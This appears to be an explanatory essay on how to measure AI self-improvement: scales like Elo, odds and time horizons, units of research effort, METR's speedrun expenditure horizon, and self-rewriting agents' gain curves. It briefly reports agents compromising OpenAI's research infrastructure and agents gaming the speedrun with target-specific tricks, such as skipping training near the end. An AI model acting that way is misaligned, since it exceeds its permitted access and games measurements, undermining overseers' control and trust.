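Chess players measure strength in Elo points. The ratings rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every player a strength such that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. Elo is the logarithm of that strength, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a program gains 400 points a year, while an opponent who starts level with it never improves. Leaving out draws, the results are:

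| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 2 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's progress is linear in Elo and exponential in the odds of winning, but its chance of winning hardly rises after the first year. Real chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and Ord points out that one could just as well call their progress exponential.

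One of Thorstad's arguments against explosive growth is that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, note that a straight line in Elo is a power law in Bradley-Terry strength. If each doubling of compute adds 60 Elo points, it multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.4, so strength grows roughly as the square root of compute. The same chess data therefore show logarithmic returns when measured in Elo and roughly square-root returns when measured in Bradley-Terry strength. In the earlier table of return curves, an AI with logarithmic returns on its own work came close to a fizzle, while one with square-root returns improved at a steady rate.

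### One run on three scales

The same ambiguity affects agents that researchers score on a set of tasks. The next table follows an imaginary agent through four improvement cycles of equal length and effort:

| Cycle | Score | Gain in points | Odds of success | Odds multiplied by | Error rate | Errors cut by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | – | 1 | – | 50% | – |
| 1 | 70% | 20 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 30% | 40% |
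| 2 | 85% | 15 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 15% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 10 | 19 | 3.4 | 5% | 67% |
| 4 | 99% | 4 | 99 | 5.2 | 1% | 80% |

Each cycle adds fewer percentage points to the agent's success rate than the last, but the odds of success grow faster than exponentially, and each cycle removes a larger share of the remaining errors than the one before. The fourth cycle adds the fewest points, yet it cuts the staff's work to a fifth of what it was after the third if they only have to deal with the agent's failures. It may save them very little if they have to check every result anyway.

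The choice of scale can also change comparisons between real systems. Zhang and colleagues' self-editing agents went from 20 to 50 per cent on one test, and Ren and colleagues' system went from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent on another. The first gain is larger in percentage points, but the second is larger as a share of errors removed, at 64 per cent compared with 38. The two are about equal in odds, since each multiplied the odds of success by about 4.

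### What survives a change of scale

Some changes of scale are harmless. Suppose capability follows the growth equation dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>, and someone reports A<sup>m</sup> instead, with m = 2 for the square or ½ for the square root. The new number follows an equation of the same form with the exponent

1 + (p − 1)/m

This is above 1 exactly when p is above 1, so squaring capability can't turn a fading loop into an accelerating one. For the same reason, measuring capability as 10<sup>ECI</sup> instead of e<sup>ECI</sup> didn't change the loop strength.

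Taking a logarithm is a more drastic change, since it turns exponential growth into linear growth. It can also change whether growth is faster than exponential. In Ord's example, where monthly growth rises from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent, A grows faster than any exponential, but its logarithm grows only with the square of time, which is slower than exponential.

Ord shows that the existence of a singularity depends less on the choice of scale. If A reaches infinity on some date, its logarithm does so on the same date, because every finite logarithm corresponds to a finite A. He calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. Switching between similar measures can neither create nor remove a singularity. His theorem about separate cycles also gives the same result on both scales, because the gains sum to infinity on both or on neither, and the cycle times don't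 change.

A singularity can still be much harder to anticipate on one scale than on another. If A starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A<sup>2</sup>, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. With a thousandth of that time left, A has reached 1,000, but its natural logarithm is only 6.9.

### Percentages near 100

Ord's result does not cover benchmark percentages, because they can't exceed 100. An agent's gains in percentage points must therefore eventually shrink, even if it keeps improving.

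*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) shows how measured progress can depend on the difficulty of the tasks. On 66 software tasks that take people 30 seconds or less, a GPT-3 model scored 65 per cent, a GPT-3.5 model 95 per cent and GPT-4 98 per cent. On 97 longer tasks, the same models scored 0, 1 and 23 per cent. Progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 looks like a plateau on the short tasks because they were too easy to measure most of what GPT-4 could newly do.

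Converting scores near 100 into odds or error rates recovers some of this information but requires better data. On a 66-task benchmark, the difference between 95 and 98 per cent is about two tasks, and one wrong answer key would limit a perfect model to 98.5 per cent. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found most "saturated" benchmarks too noisy to measure reliability. With enough data, differences between models with scores near 100 can be measured. On one type of school mathematics problem, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated failure rates of 0.025 per cent for one model and 0.061 per cent for another. Their scores differ by less than a twentieth of a percentage point, but the second model fails about 2.4 times as often.

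A ceiling also affects the question Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about, whether one project would pull away from the rest. Suppose two laboratories start with an error rate of 50 per cent, and one halves it every year while the other halves it every two years. The leader is 12.5 points ahead after two years. After ten years it is only 1.5 points ahead, so the follower seems to have caught up even though it makes 32 times as many errors. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any bounded measure that never falls as compute increases, such a gap must eventually close, even if one developer's compute keeps growing exponentially faster than the other's.

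### Infinite time horizons

METR's time horizon has no such ceiling. It is the length of task, in skilled human time, that an agent completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimate it by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The equation for the curve is equivalent to

odds of success = (h/t)<sup>β</sup>

where h is the horizon, t is how long the task takes a person and β measures how steeply success falls with length. Agents' horizons at 80 per cent success are 4 to 6 times shorter than at 50 per cent, which puts β at roughly 0.8 to 1. Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the odds on any given task by 1.7 to 2. Exponential growth in the horizon would look like diminishing returns on a fixed set of tasks. With β at 1, horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours give success rates of 50, 67, 80 and 89 per cent on a one-hour task.

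The horizon has the opposite defect to a percentage, because it can become infinite while the underlying improvement is modest. Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple model in which a task consists of many independent steps and one mistake ruins it. If each step fails with probability ε, the agent completes tasks of about 0.69/ε steps half the time. Suppose its reliability per step rises by one percentage point a year:

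| Year | Reliability per step | Horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 14 |
| 1 | 96% | 17 |
| 2 | 97% | 23 |
| 3 | 98% | 34 |
| 4 | 99% | 69 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The horizon becomes infinite in year 5, while reliability rises in a straight line and stops at 100 per cent. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a physics term for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole contained an infinity at the hole's outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that other coordinates remove it.

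Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so they can complete long tasks without perfect steps, which makes an infinite horizon easier to reach. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI that completed tasks of every length at least half the time would have an infinite 50 per cent horizon, although it might still fail often. Ord adds that such a system might lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that other systems might solve harder problems with far less compute. Because the horizon measures duration rather than speed, he also doubts that a longer one would rapidly shorten cycle times. A horizon that grows faster than exponentially is therefore weak evidence of an intelligence explosion.

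Time horizons become impossible to measure long before they become infinite. In a July 2026 review of capability metrics, METR cites a case in which the UK AI Security Institute could calculate time horizons only by limiting how much text its agents could process, because without the limit they succeeded too often. Within the measurable range, the horizon remains useful for studying the self-improvement loop, because an agent that can work alone for a day can take over larger pieces of research than one that needs help every hour.

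### Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. On this curve, each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor, much as Elo points do in chess. They combine many benchmarks of different difficulty so they can still measure progress after scores on individual benchmarks reach their ceilings.

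The scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, or 66 per cent higher. If they had chosen a benchmark one unit easier, GPT-5 would be only 40 per cent higher. Percentage gains on this scale therefore mean nothing, so one can't apply the test of rising proportional growth to them directly.

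Differences in points are more informative. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. They also found that METR's time horizon grows roughly exponentially with their capability score, so a year's progress multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. By the same conversion, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 corresponds to a horizon nearly 50 times as long. A constant gain in points per year can thus mean exponential progress, and a rising gain means faster than exponential progress on the e<sup>ECI</sup> scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, which on that scale means the growth rate nearly doubled.

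This interpretation depends on the S-shaped curve, which Ho and colleagues chose because it is simple and because benchmark scores generally follow such a shape. A different curve could space the same models differently, and a small change in points per year might then disappear.

### Capability as a saving in cost

Fogelson and colleagues argue that the right scale depends on what people want from a system. They imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each interval, a measure that can't improve beyond zero errors. The other wants the agent to complete ever longer tasks with a tolerable error rate, and task length has no such limit.

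For a feedback loop, what matters is how much an improvement helps with the next one. Burtsev accordingly defines capability by the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, at fixed prices for resources such as compute. For a list of tasks q, with weights w<sub>q</sub> that add up to 1, capability is

x = Σ w<sub>q</sub> ln(old cost of q / new cost of q)

If the cost of every task halves, x rises by ln 2, or about 0.69. If one task's cost falls to a half and another's to an eighth, and both have equal weight, x rises by about 1.39, the same as if both costs had fallen to a quarter. Holding prices fixed ensures that cheaper chips don't count as better AI.

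This scale has a natural zero, which means no saving, and its unit has a practical meaning. If x rises by 0.69 for the tasks that make up AI research, the same budget buys about twice as much of that work. Costs can also keep falling after the success rate has reached its ceiling. We can then ask whether each doubling of what the budget buys makes the next doubling come sooner. The answer still depends on what we count as the effort that produced the saving.

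The weights can change the result considerably. Suppose a laboratory spends 90 per cent of its budget on experiments and 10 per cent on writing code, and writing code becomes 100 times cheaper while experiments cost the same. Then x corresponds to a tenfold saving if the weights are equal, and a 1.6-fold saving if they match the budget shares. But the same work would still cost 90.1 per cent of the original budget, which is only a 1.1-fold saving. For large changes, even sensible weights can overstate how much the loop has gained.

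The main drawback of the definition is that it covers only the chosen tasks. Burtsev calls x a local coordinate for research capability, "not a universal scalar measure of intelligence". If the old system could not do a task at any price, the ratio of costs is infinite, so one has to leave out the task and the new ability with it. This omission may be large, because a 2026 study by Jessica McFadyen and others, cited in METR's review, found that newer models improved mainly by completing more tasks, more reliably, and less by completing the same tasks more cheaply.

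One could compare each system with its predecessor on the tasks both can do, then multiply the savings across generations, much as statisticians link price indices when new products replace old ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a related index of capability-adjusted prices for AI services. Its capability scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, but neither affects the index. However, market prices include profit margins, and a linked index does not count a new ability in the generation that first acquires it.

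A cost measure could reach infinity even if AI lacked general intelligence. Ord doubts that current AI systems would excel at every intellectual task with unlimited effective compute, because much recent progress depends on training with answers that a program can check. A laboratory could make coding and routine experiments almost free and still lack an AI that was good at deciding which questions to study.

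## Which unit of effort to divide by

Researchers who agree on a scale for capability still have to decide what to divide the gain by, and the choice matters. Suppose AI agents speed up a program over three rounds of 100 iterations each. Every iteration takes one agent an hour and uses a million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. The gain shrinks from 10 per cent in the first round to 8 and then 6.4. The price of a million tokens falls from $10 to $8 and then $6.40, and the number of agents working in parallel grows from one to two and then four. The agents keep 20 edits in the first round, 10 in the second and 5 in the third, and a person spends an hour checking each one.

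| Percentage gain per | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 iterations | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | falls |
| accepted edit | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.28 | rises |
| hour on the clock | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.26 | rises |
| hour of human checking | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.28 | rises |
| million tokens | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.064 | falls |
| $1,000 spent on tokens | 10 | 10 | 10 | level |

The return per dollar also depends on which costs and prices we use. If we include the person's pay at $150 an hour, the gain per $1,000 rises from 2.5 to 3.5 and then 4.6. If we count only tokens, at the first-round price throughout, the gain falls from 10 to 6.4.

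### Iterations and accepted edits

The gain per iteration shows whether a system's next attempt is likely to achieve as much as its last. It is a poor way to compare systems, because an iteration has no standard size. One iteration produces a single new agent in Zhang and colleagues' system but several alternative changes in Ren and colleagues'.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, one participant tried about 30 ideas over three days and made training 3.1 per cent faster. When METR set AI agents the same task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants and gained about 1 per cent. The participant gained roughly 70 times as much per attempt, but many of the agent's attempts only changed a few settings.

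The gain per accepted edit measures how much a successful change helps, but leaves out the effort spent on failures. Speedrun participants told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. The figure also depends on how strict the acceptance test is, and an accepted edit may not last. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a run in which the model Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had helped it set an earlier record, because a later change had made them useless.

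### Clock time and human hours

Clock time is the right unit for asking how soon a given level of capability will arrive. But a laboratory can raise its gain per hour by running more agents, even if none of them has improved, and interruptions lower it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training on 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused some training for two weeks, so slower progress that summer would not be evidence of diminishing returns.

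Gain per human hour is a useful measure while people are the scarcest input. But it rises whenever agents take over work, even if they do it slowly and at great expense. A fully automated laboratory would use no human hours, so its return per human hour would be infinite whether progress was speeding up or dying out.

### Tokens, compute and money

The gain per token shows how efficiently an agent uses its model. Token counts don't translate directly into cost, because prices vary by model. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists a price of $30 for a million output tokens from the largest model in the family, Sol, and $6 from the smallest, Luna. Token counts also leave out experiments, which accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most of METR's speedrun runs.

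The gain per unit of compute shows what a laboratory can achieve with the chips it has. It leaves out staff, and total compute can stay nearly the same even when researchers change how they use it. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, the chips allocated to one kind of training on them fell by 59 per cent in a week. Increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of that decline, so the total barely changed.

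Money can combine all these inputs, but prices may change for reasons unrelated to the agents being measured. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) reported that the medium-sized model, Terra, matched GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. A customer who switched would get twice the gain per dollar from the same number of equally useful tokens. Market prices can also differ from what a project gives up. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs that took 14,000 chip-hours on computers that would otherwise have been idle.

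### A spending-weighted index

To estimate the research return r for a whole laboratory, one needs a single figure for the growth in effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it as

g<sub>R</sub> = S<sub>L</sub>g<sub>L</sub> + S<sub>E</sub>g<sub>E</sub> + S<sub>K</sub>g<sub>K</sub>

Each g on the right is a continuous growth rate, and each S is a share of research spending. L stands for staff, E for experimental compute and K for inference compute, which runs the AI systems that help with research. Using spending shares as weights assumes, like the earlier estimate of s from spending, that a laboratory divides its budget as productively as possible. If it budgets badly, the shares still reflect how valuable it believes each input is.

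Suppose staff take 30 per cent of the budget, experiments 60 per cent and inference 10 per cent. In one year, staff double, experimental compute triples and inference compute grows tenfold. Research effort then triples, since 2<sup>0.3</sup> × 3<sup>0.6</sup> × 10<sup>0.1</sup> is about 3. If algorithmic efficiency also triples, r is 1. Dividing by headcount alone would give an r of 1.6.

One can also start from total spending, but then has to subtract the growth in prices:

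g<sub>R</sub> = g<sub>spending</sub> − g<sub>prices</sub>

Suppose a laboratory that splits its spending equally between staff and compute doubles its budget. If wages rise by 10 per cent and compute becomes 30 per cent cheaper, the laboratory gets about 2.3 times as much research effort. An ordinary inflation index would miss this, because wages and compute prices move in opposite directions. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask laboratories to publish their annual research spending and a price index of their own.

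Most of the other data are missing too, including figures for spending on inference. Laboratories publish total headcounts but don't separate researchers from other staff, and outsiders know little about what makes up experimental compute. Epoch AI has estimated some laboratories' spending on research compute from public filings, but not how that spending changed over time.

The index also counts the amount of inference compute but not the quality of the model running on it. In the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use elsewhere, raising a model's ECI score by one point adds as much labour as increasing inference compute by 16 to 35 per cent. Leaving out model quality therefore understates the growth in effort and overstates r.

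### Why headcount no longer works

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for "internal coding inference", or running coding models for its own staff, had risen 100-fold over six months. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less, but OpenAI did not publish the starting or final figure.

The choice of weight is critical for an input that grows this fast. If inference went from 0.1 to 10 per cent of the budget, hundredfold growth would add only 0.5 per cent to effort at the starting weight but 58 per cent at the final weight. The weights therefore have to change as the budget shares change.

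A larger share also doesn't necessarily mean more total effort. If total compute and prices stay the same, every extra chip used for inference is one fewer for experiments. If the index's weights are continuously updated, the gain in inference and the loss in experiments cancel out. OpenAI's total compute did grow, so its inference compute must have grown more than 100-fold, but the growth in total effort is unknown.

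Other figures from the company show how much work a headcount now leaves out. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use of its coding agent in the research department, measured in output tokens, was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025. According to OpenAI, agents there worked fewer hours than people until June. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The combined total rose from less than 2 days per human workday to 4.1 in under three months, but a count of people alone would have shown no change.

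These days of work are not equivalent, since more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI cautions that its adoption figures don't measure research progress on their own. The agents' cost is still substantial. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes for a junior AI researcher, an eight-hour day of human work costs $1,200.

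### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed comparing agents with people by what each achieves for the same money. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person make equal improvements. The agent is the better choice for smaller budgets, and the person for larger ones. If s<sub>A</sub>(x) and s<sub>H</sub>(x) are the improvements that an agent and a person make after spending x, the horizon is the largest x for which s<sub>A</sub>(x) ≥ s<sub>H</sub>(x).

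Suppose a person speeds up a program by 1 per cent for every $2,500 spent, while an agent speeds it up by 1 per cent for $500 and then makes no further progress. The horizon is $2,500, the point at which the person catches up. The best plan is to use the agent for the first 1 per cent and then switch to the person, which saves $2,000 over using the person alone. METR considers this saving a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value, but finds the horizon easier to estimate.

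Running the agent again might not bring another 1 per cent. METR compares agents to apple pickers who quickly clear the low branches but can't reach the high ones, so the horizon is shorter if other agents have already worked on the problem. If an agent outperformed people at every budget, it would have no finite horizon. Researchers could then measure its returns in dollars per 1 per cent, or as an elasticity, as economists do for human research.

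### What 1 per cent costs people

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun. Participants train a model with 124 million parameters on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it predicts unseen text to a target accuracy. The chips and the target stay the same, but participants can change the model's design, the training method and the code. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes, a 33-fold speed-up.

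In an April 2026 analysis, METR traced where the ideas behind the first 77 records came from. Techniques copied from elsewhere made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ones made it another 3.0 times as fast, and original ones another 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an original idea, a training method called Muon that developers of much larger models later adopted. A third of the later records introduced original ideas. Four records are credited to an AI agent alongside a person, and METR found none of these especially deep.

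Copying an idea takes little labour because someone else has already done the research. Each 1 per cent of speed-up cost about $200 in labour before record 19, in January 2025, and about $2,500 afterwards. Much of this increase came from participants running out of other people's ideas to copy, so counting only the hours spent on the speedrun overstates the fall in research productivity.

The later figure is based on little data. METR asked two leading participants about six records, which took them an estimated 142 hours and brought a total speed-up of 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours per 1 per cent. METR also used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate the hours spent on every record from its code and discussion. This gave about 10 hours per 1 per cent, but the model's estimates for the six records were too low by a factor of 1.58. Correcting for that gives about 16 hours per 1 per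 cent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

The 95 per cent interval for the correction is 1.07 to 2.62, which would put the time between 11 and 26 hours. The time also excludes about 500 hours that one participant spent in a year thinking about the speedrun and discussing it with others. That is 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two participants reported for the six records.

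The labour needed for each 1 per cent improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, this corresponds to β close to 0, which would mean a fixed workforce could sustain exponential progress. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and the labour needed could actually have risen if the uncounted work were included.

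### What agents achieved

METR gave each agent up to $10,000 to spend over five days on model use and experiments. The agents started from record 78, which trains in 85.56 seconds, and could run experiments on 32 H100 chips. METR tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8. It then ran every apparent improvement at least 40 more times, because training times vary by chance.

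In these checks, the gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 had made training about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. At METR's estimate of the human cost, a person could have achieved about 4 per cent with $10,000. The resulting horizons depend heavily on that estimate:

| Assumed human cost of 1 per cent | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
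| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the order of the two models changes in the first row. The $14,400 is more than METR let any agent spend, so it is an extrapolation.

METR attributes some of the cost to its own set-up, since the agents ran many experiments and probably used the chips inefficiently. But cheaper experiments would hardly have lengthened the horizon. If Opus 4.8 had made the same 1.5 per cent gain at no cost, a person would still have matched it after spending $3,750. A much longer horizon would require the agent to find more improvements.

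The value of the agents' ideas is also open to dispute. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the ideas good enough to adopt, but these accounted for only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. He praised GPT-5.5's new way of loading data and rejected tricks that worked only for the exact target, such as skipping part of the training just before the end.

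METR estimates that people spent 1,650 hours, worth about $250,000, on all 82 records. The longest horizon is little more than 1 per cent of that. Comparing results is more informative. People have cut the training time by 57 per cent since record 19, while the best agent cut what remained by about 1.5 per cent. METR concludes that agents working alone had contributed little to the speedrun. Its experiment did not test people and agents working together, which could achieve more than either alone.

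### Newer models

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own NanoGPT test, GPT-5.5 scored 2.65 per cent, Sol 9.69 per cent and the cheaper Terra 14.5 per cent. If these were speed-ups from a starting point as highly optimised as METR's, matching Sol's result would have cost a person about $25,000. But OpenAI's announcement gives neither the starting point nor the cost of the runs, so one can't calculate a horizon from it.

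Prime Intellect tested newer models on a different version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds. A method can need fewer steps but take longer over each, so the results don't convert into METR's percentages. In May 2026 an agent using Opus 4.7 had set a record of 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. By August the human record was 2,600. For its August experiment, Prime Intellect gave 18 models eight Nvidia H200 chips per run, no internet access and a starting point of 3,290 steps. Some of the results were:

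| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

Fable 5's best result closed 82 per cent of the gap to the human record, and Opus 5's closed 54 per cent. After 24 hours, the figures were 41 and 36 per cent, so much of Fable 5's final lead came after the first day, in a run that lasted three times as long. Sol was ahead of Opus 4.8 after a day but finished behind it.

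Prime Intellect also compared the models at equal numbers of experiments and equal numbers of output tokens. Fable 5 and Opus 5 led on every measure, which suggests that they used their experiments better and did not just run more. The stronger models repeated borderline tests and returned to failed ideas after other parts of the method had changed. No model invented a fundamentally new method. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued the best one after 24 hours if it looked promising. The run lengths in the table leave out the other runs, so they understate the effort behind each result.

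### Matching the unit to the claim

Money or compute is the right unit for judging whether a loop pays for itself, which depends on where people use the improvement. A $10,000 run that makes training 1.5 per cent cheaper breaks even once people apply the improvement to about $670,000 of training. One speedrun takes less than a fifth of a chip-hour, so the agent's discovery would hardly ever repay its cost if people used it only for speedruns. On a $100 million training run, it would save $1.5 million if it still worked at that scale.

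An improvement loop can be profitable without sustaining its own acceleration, because each gain can earn back the money spent on it and still lead to a smaller gain next time. For claims about what would happen without outside inputs, compute is a safer unit of effort than money, because cheaper chips raise the gain per dollar without making the loop stronger.

Time is the right unit for claims about speed, such as how long a government has to prepare, but only if the number of agents and chips used is also reported. To compare improvers, researchers should give them the same fixed budget and count all the resources used, including those used in failed runs. METR adds that agents should know the budget in advance, because a good plan for a day's work differs from a good plan for a week's. An agent's results after the first day of an eight-day run may therefore understate what it could do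 if it knew it had only one day.

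## What gain curves of self-rewriting agents show

Experiments with self-rewriting agents are usually known for their starting and final scores, but we need the scores in between to see whether later cycles brought as much improvement as earlier ones. The two best-known experiments date from 2025. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues, which keeps an archive of agents that edit their own code. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, by Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, describes the other, in which the best agent so far writes the next one.

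A third system is autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to Fortune (2026), he ran a coding agent for two days, and it tried 700 ways to improve the training of a small language model. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that each trial lasted about five minutes on one H100 chip.

| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-Improving Coding Agent | autoresearch |
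|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), with o1 to suggest changes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), with o3-mini for reasoning | whichever coding agent the user picks |
| What the agent may edit | its own code, but not the archive or the choice of parents | its own code, including prompts and tools | one file of training code for another model |
| Attempts | 80 | 15 | about 700 |
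| Cost | about $22,000 | about $7,000 | about two days of five-minute trials |
| Result | 20 to 50% on SWE-bench | 17 to 53% on 50 SWE-bench tasks | about 20 changes kept, training 11% faster |
| Result with a fixed improver | 39% | none reported | the improver is always fixed |

The first two systems used a model from October 2024, and their scores are now out of date. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists an agent that starts at 70.6 per cent on SWE-bench, well above either system's final score.

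The agent in autoresearch edits the code that trains a much smaller model, which never does any research. The agent doesn't rewrite itself, so autoresearch is an example of what an unchanged improver can achieve.

### Scores by iteration

Robeyns and colleagues published the score after every iteration. In each one, the best agent so far looks through the earlier results, picks an improvement and adds it to the code. "Best" depends on a formula that gives half the weight to test scores and a quarter each to cost and speed. The scores on SWE-bench are easier to follow in groups of four:

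| Iterations | Scores (per cent) | Average | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 17, 14, 17, 22 | 17.5 | – |
| 4–7 | 38, 30, 37, 33 | 34.5 | 17 |
| 8–11 | 27, 47, 46, 44 | 41 | 6.5 |
| 12–15 | 44, 27, 53, 51 | 43.8 | 2.8 |

The gains shrink from group to group. They also shrink when measured in odds of success, which rise by factors of 2.5, 1.3 and 1.1. The last gain may be entirely due to chance. With only 50 tasks, luck can easily move a score by several points, and the score fell to 27 per cent at iteration 13 before it jumped to 53.

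Part of the early rise came from the agents working faster. They had five minutes per task, and the first agent could change a file only by rewriting all of it. Once later agents could edit part of a file, they finished more tasks in time. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit may have made the starting scores lower than one would expect from the model.

*Darwin Godel Machine*, a summary on the Hugging Face website, gives two intermediate scores for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Agent 6 scored 23.3 per cent, and its descendant, agent 24, scored 40.5 per cent. If the agents are numbered in the order they appeared, the best score rose by at least 20 points in the first 24 iterations and by at most 10 in the other 56.

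In the lineage that led to the best agent, the versions produced at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but later versions outscored all their predecessors. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the research, adds on its page *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that some weak ancestors were essential to later breakthroughs. A run whose scores have stalled may therefore still improve.

In autoresearch, the agent kept about one in 35 of the changes it tried. Karpathy then applied all 20 of the kept changes to a larger model, and together they made its training 11 per cent faster, or about half a per cent per change.

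### Holding the improver fixed

To find out how much self-improvement contributes, one can compare the full system with a version in which the improver never changes. Zhang and colleagues did this, and also tried two other ways of choosing parents:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent writes every new version | 39.0% | 28.0% |
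| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent wrote every new version, improved agents had no chance to make better changes. The original agent could still build on its earlier successes, and scores rose 19 points on SWE-bench, almost two thirds of the full system's gain. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, scores rose 14 points, compared with 24 for the full system. Repeated attempts by an unchanged agent can therefore account for most of the rise.

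Self-improvement may explain the rest, but the budgets were unequal. The full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, or roughly $730 per point gained, and the run with the fixed improver cost about $10,000, or roughly $530 per point. More money might not have closed the gap, because Zhang and colleagues report that the fixed improver's gains tapered off early.

The full system also produced more agents that could still edit code, about 41 (51 per cent) compared with 26 (32.5 per cent) under the fixed improver. This may itself be a benefit of self-improvement, since an agent that programs better should break its own code less often.

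Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot. The scores averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The 10-point difference there is therefore probably real if the fixed version's scores vary as little. The SWE-bench results come from single runs.

Removing the archive did much more damage than holding the improver fixed. Without the archive, one bad edit handicaps every later agent, and the system gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. The curve thus depends heavily on the search procedure, which the agents can't edit. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead chooses parents by how productive their whole line of descendants is, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* explains. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports better results than earlier methods with less processor time, so part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's slowdown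 may have come from its search procedure.

### The best of many attempts

A curve of the best score so far flattens even if the improver never changes. Suppose an agent makes many independent attempts to write a better version of itself and never gets any better at it. The scores of these versions follow a bell curve with an average of 25 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points, and we keep only the best:

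| Attempts | Expected best score | Gain since the row above | Gain per extra attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | – | – |
| 5 | 36.6% | 11.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 40.4% | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 43.7% | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 46.6% | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| 80 | 49.3% | 2.7 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 51.7% | 2.4 | 0.03 |

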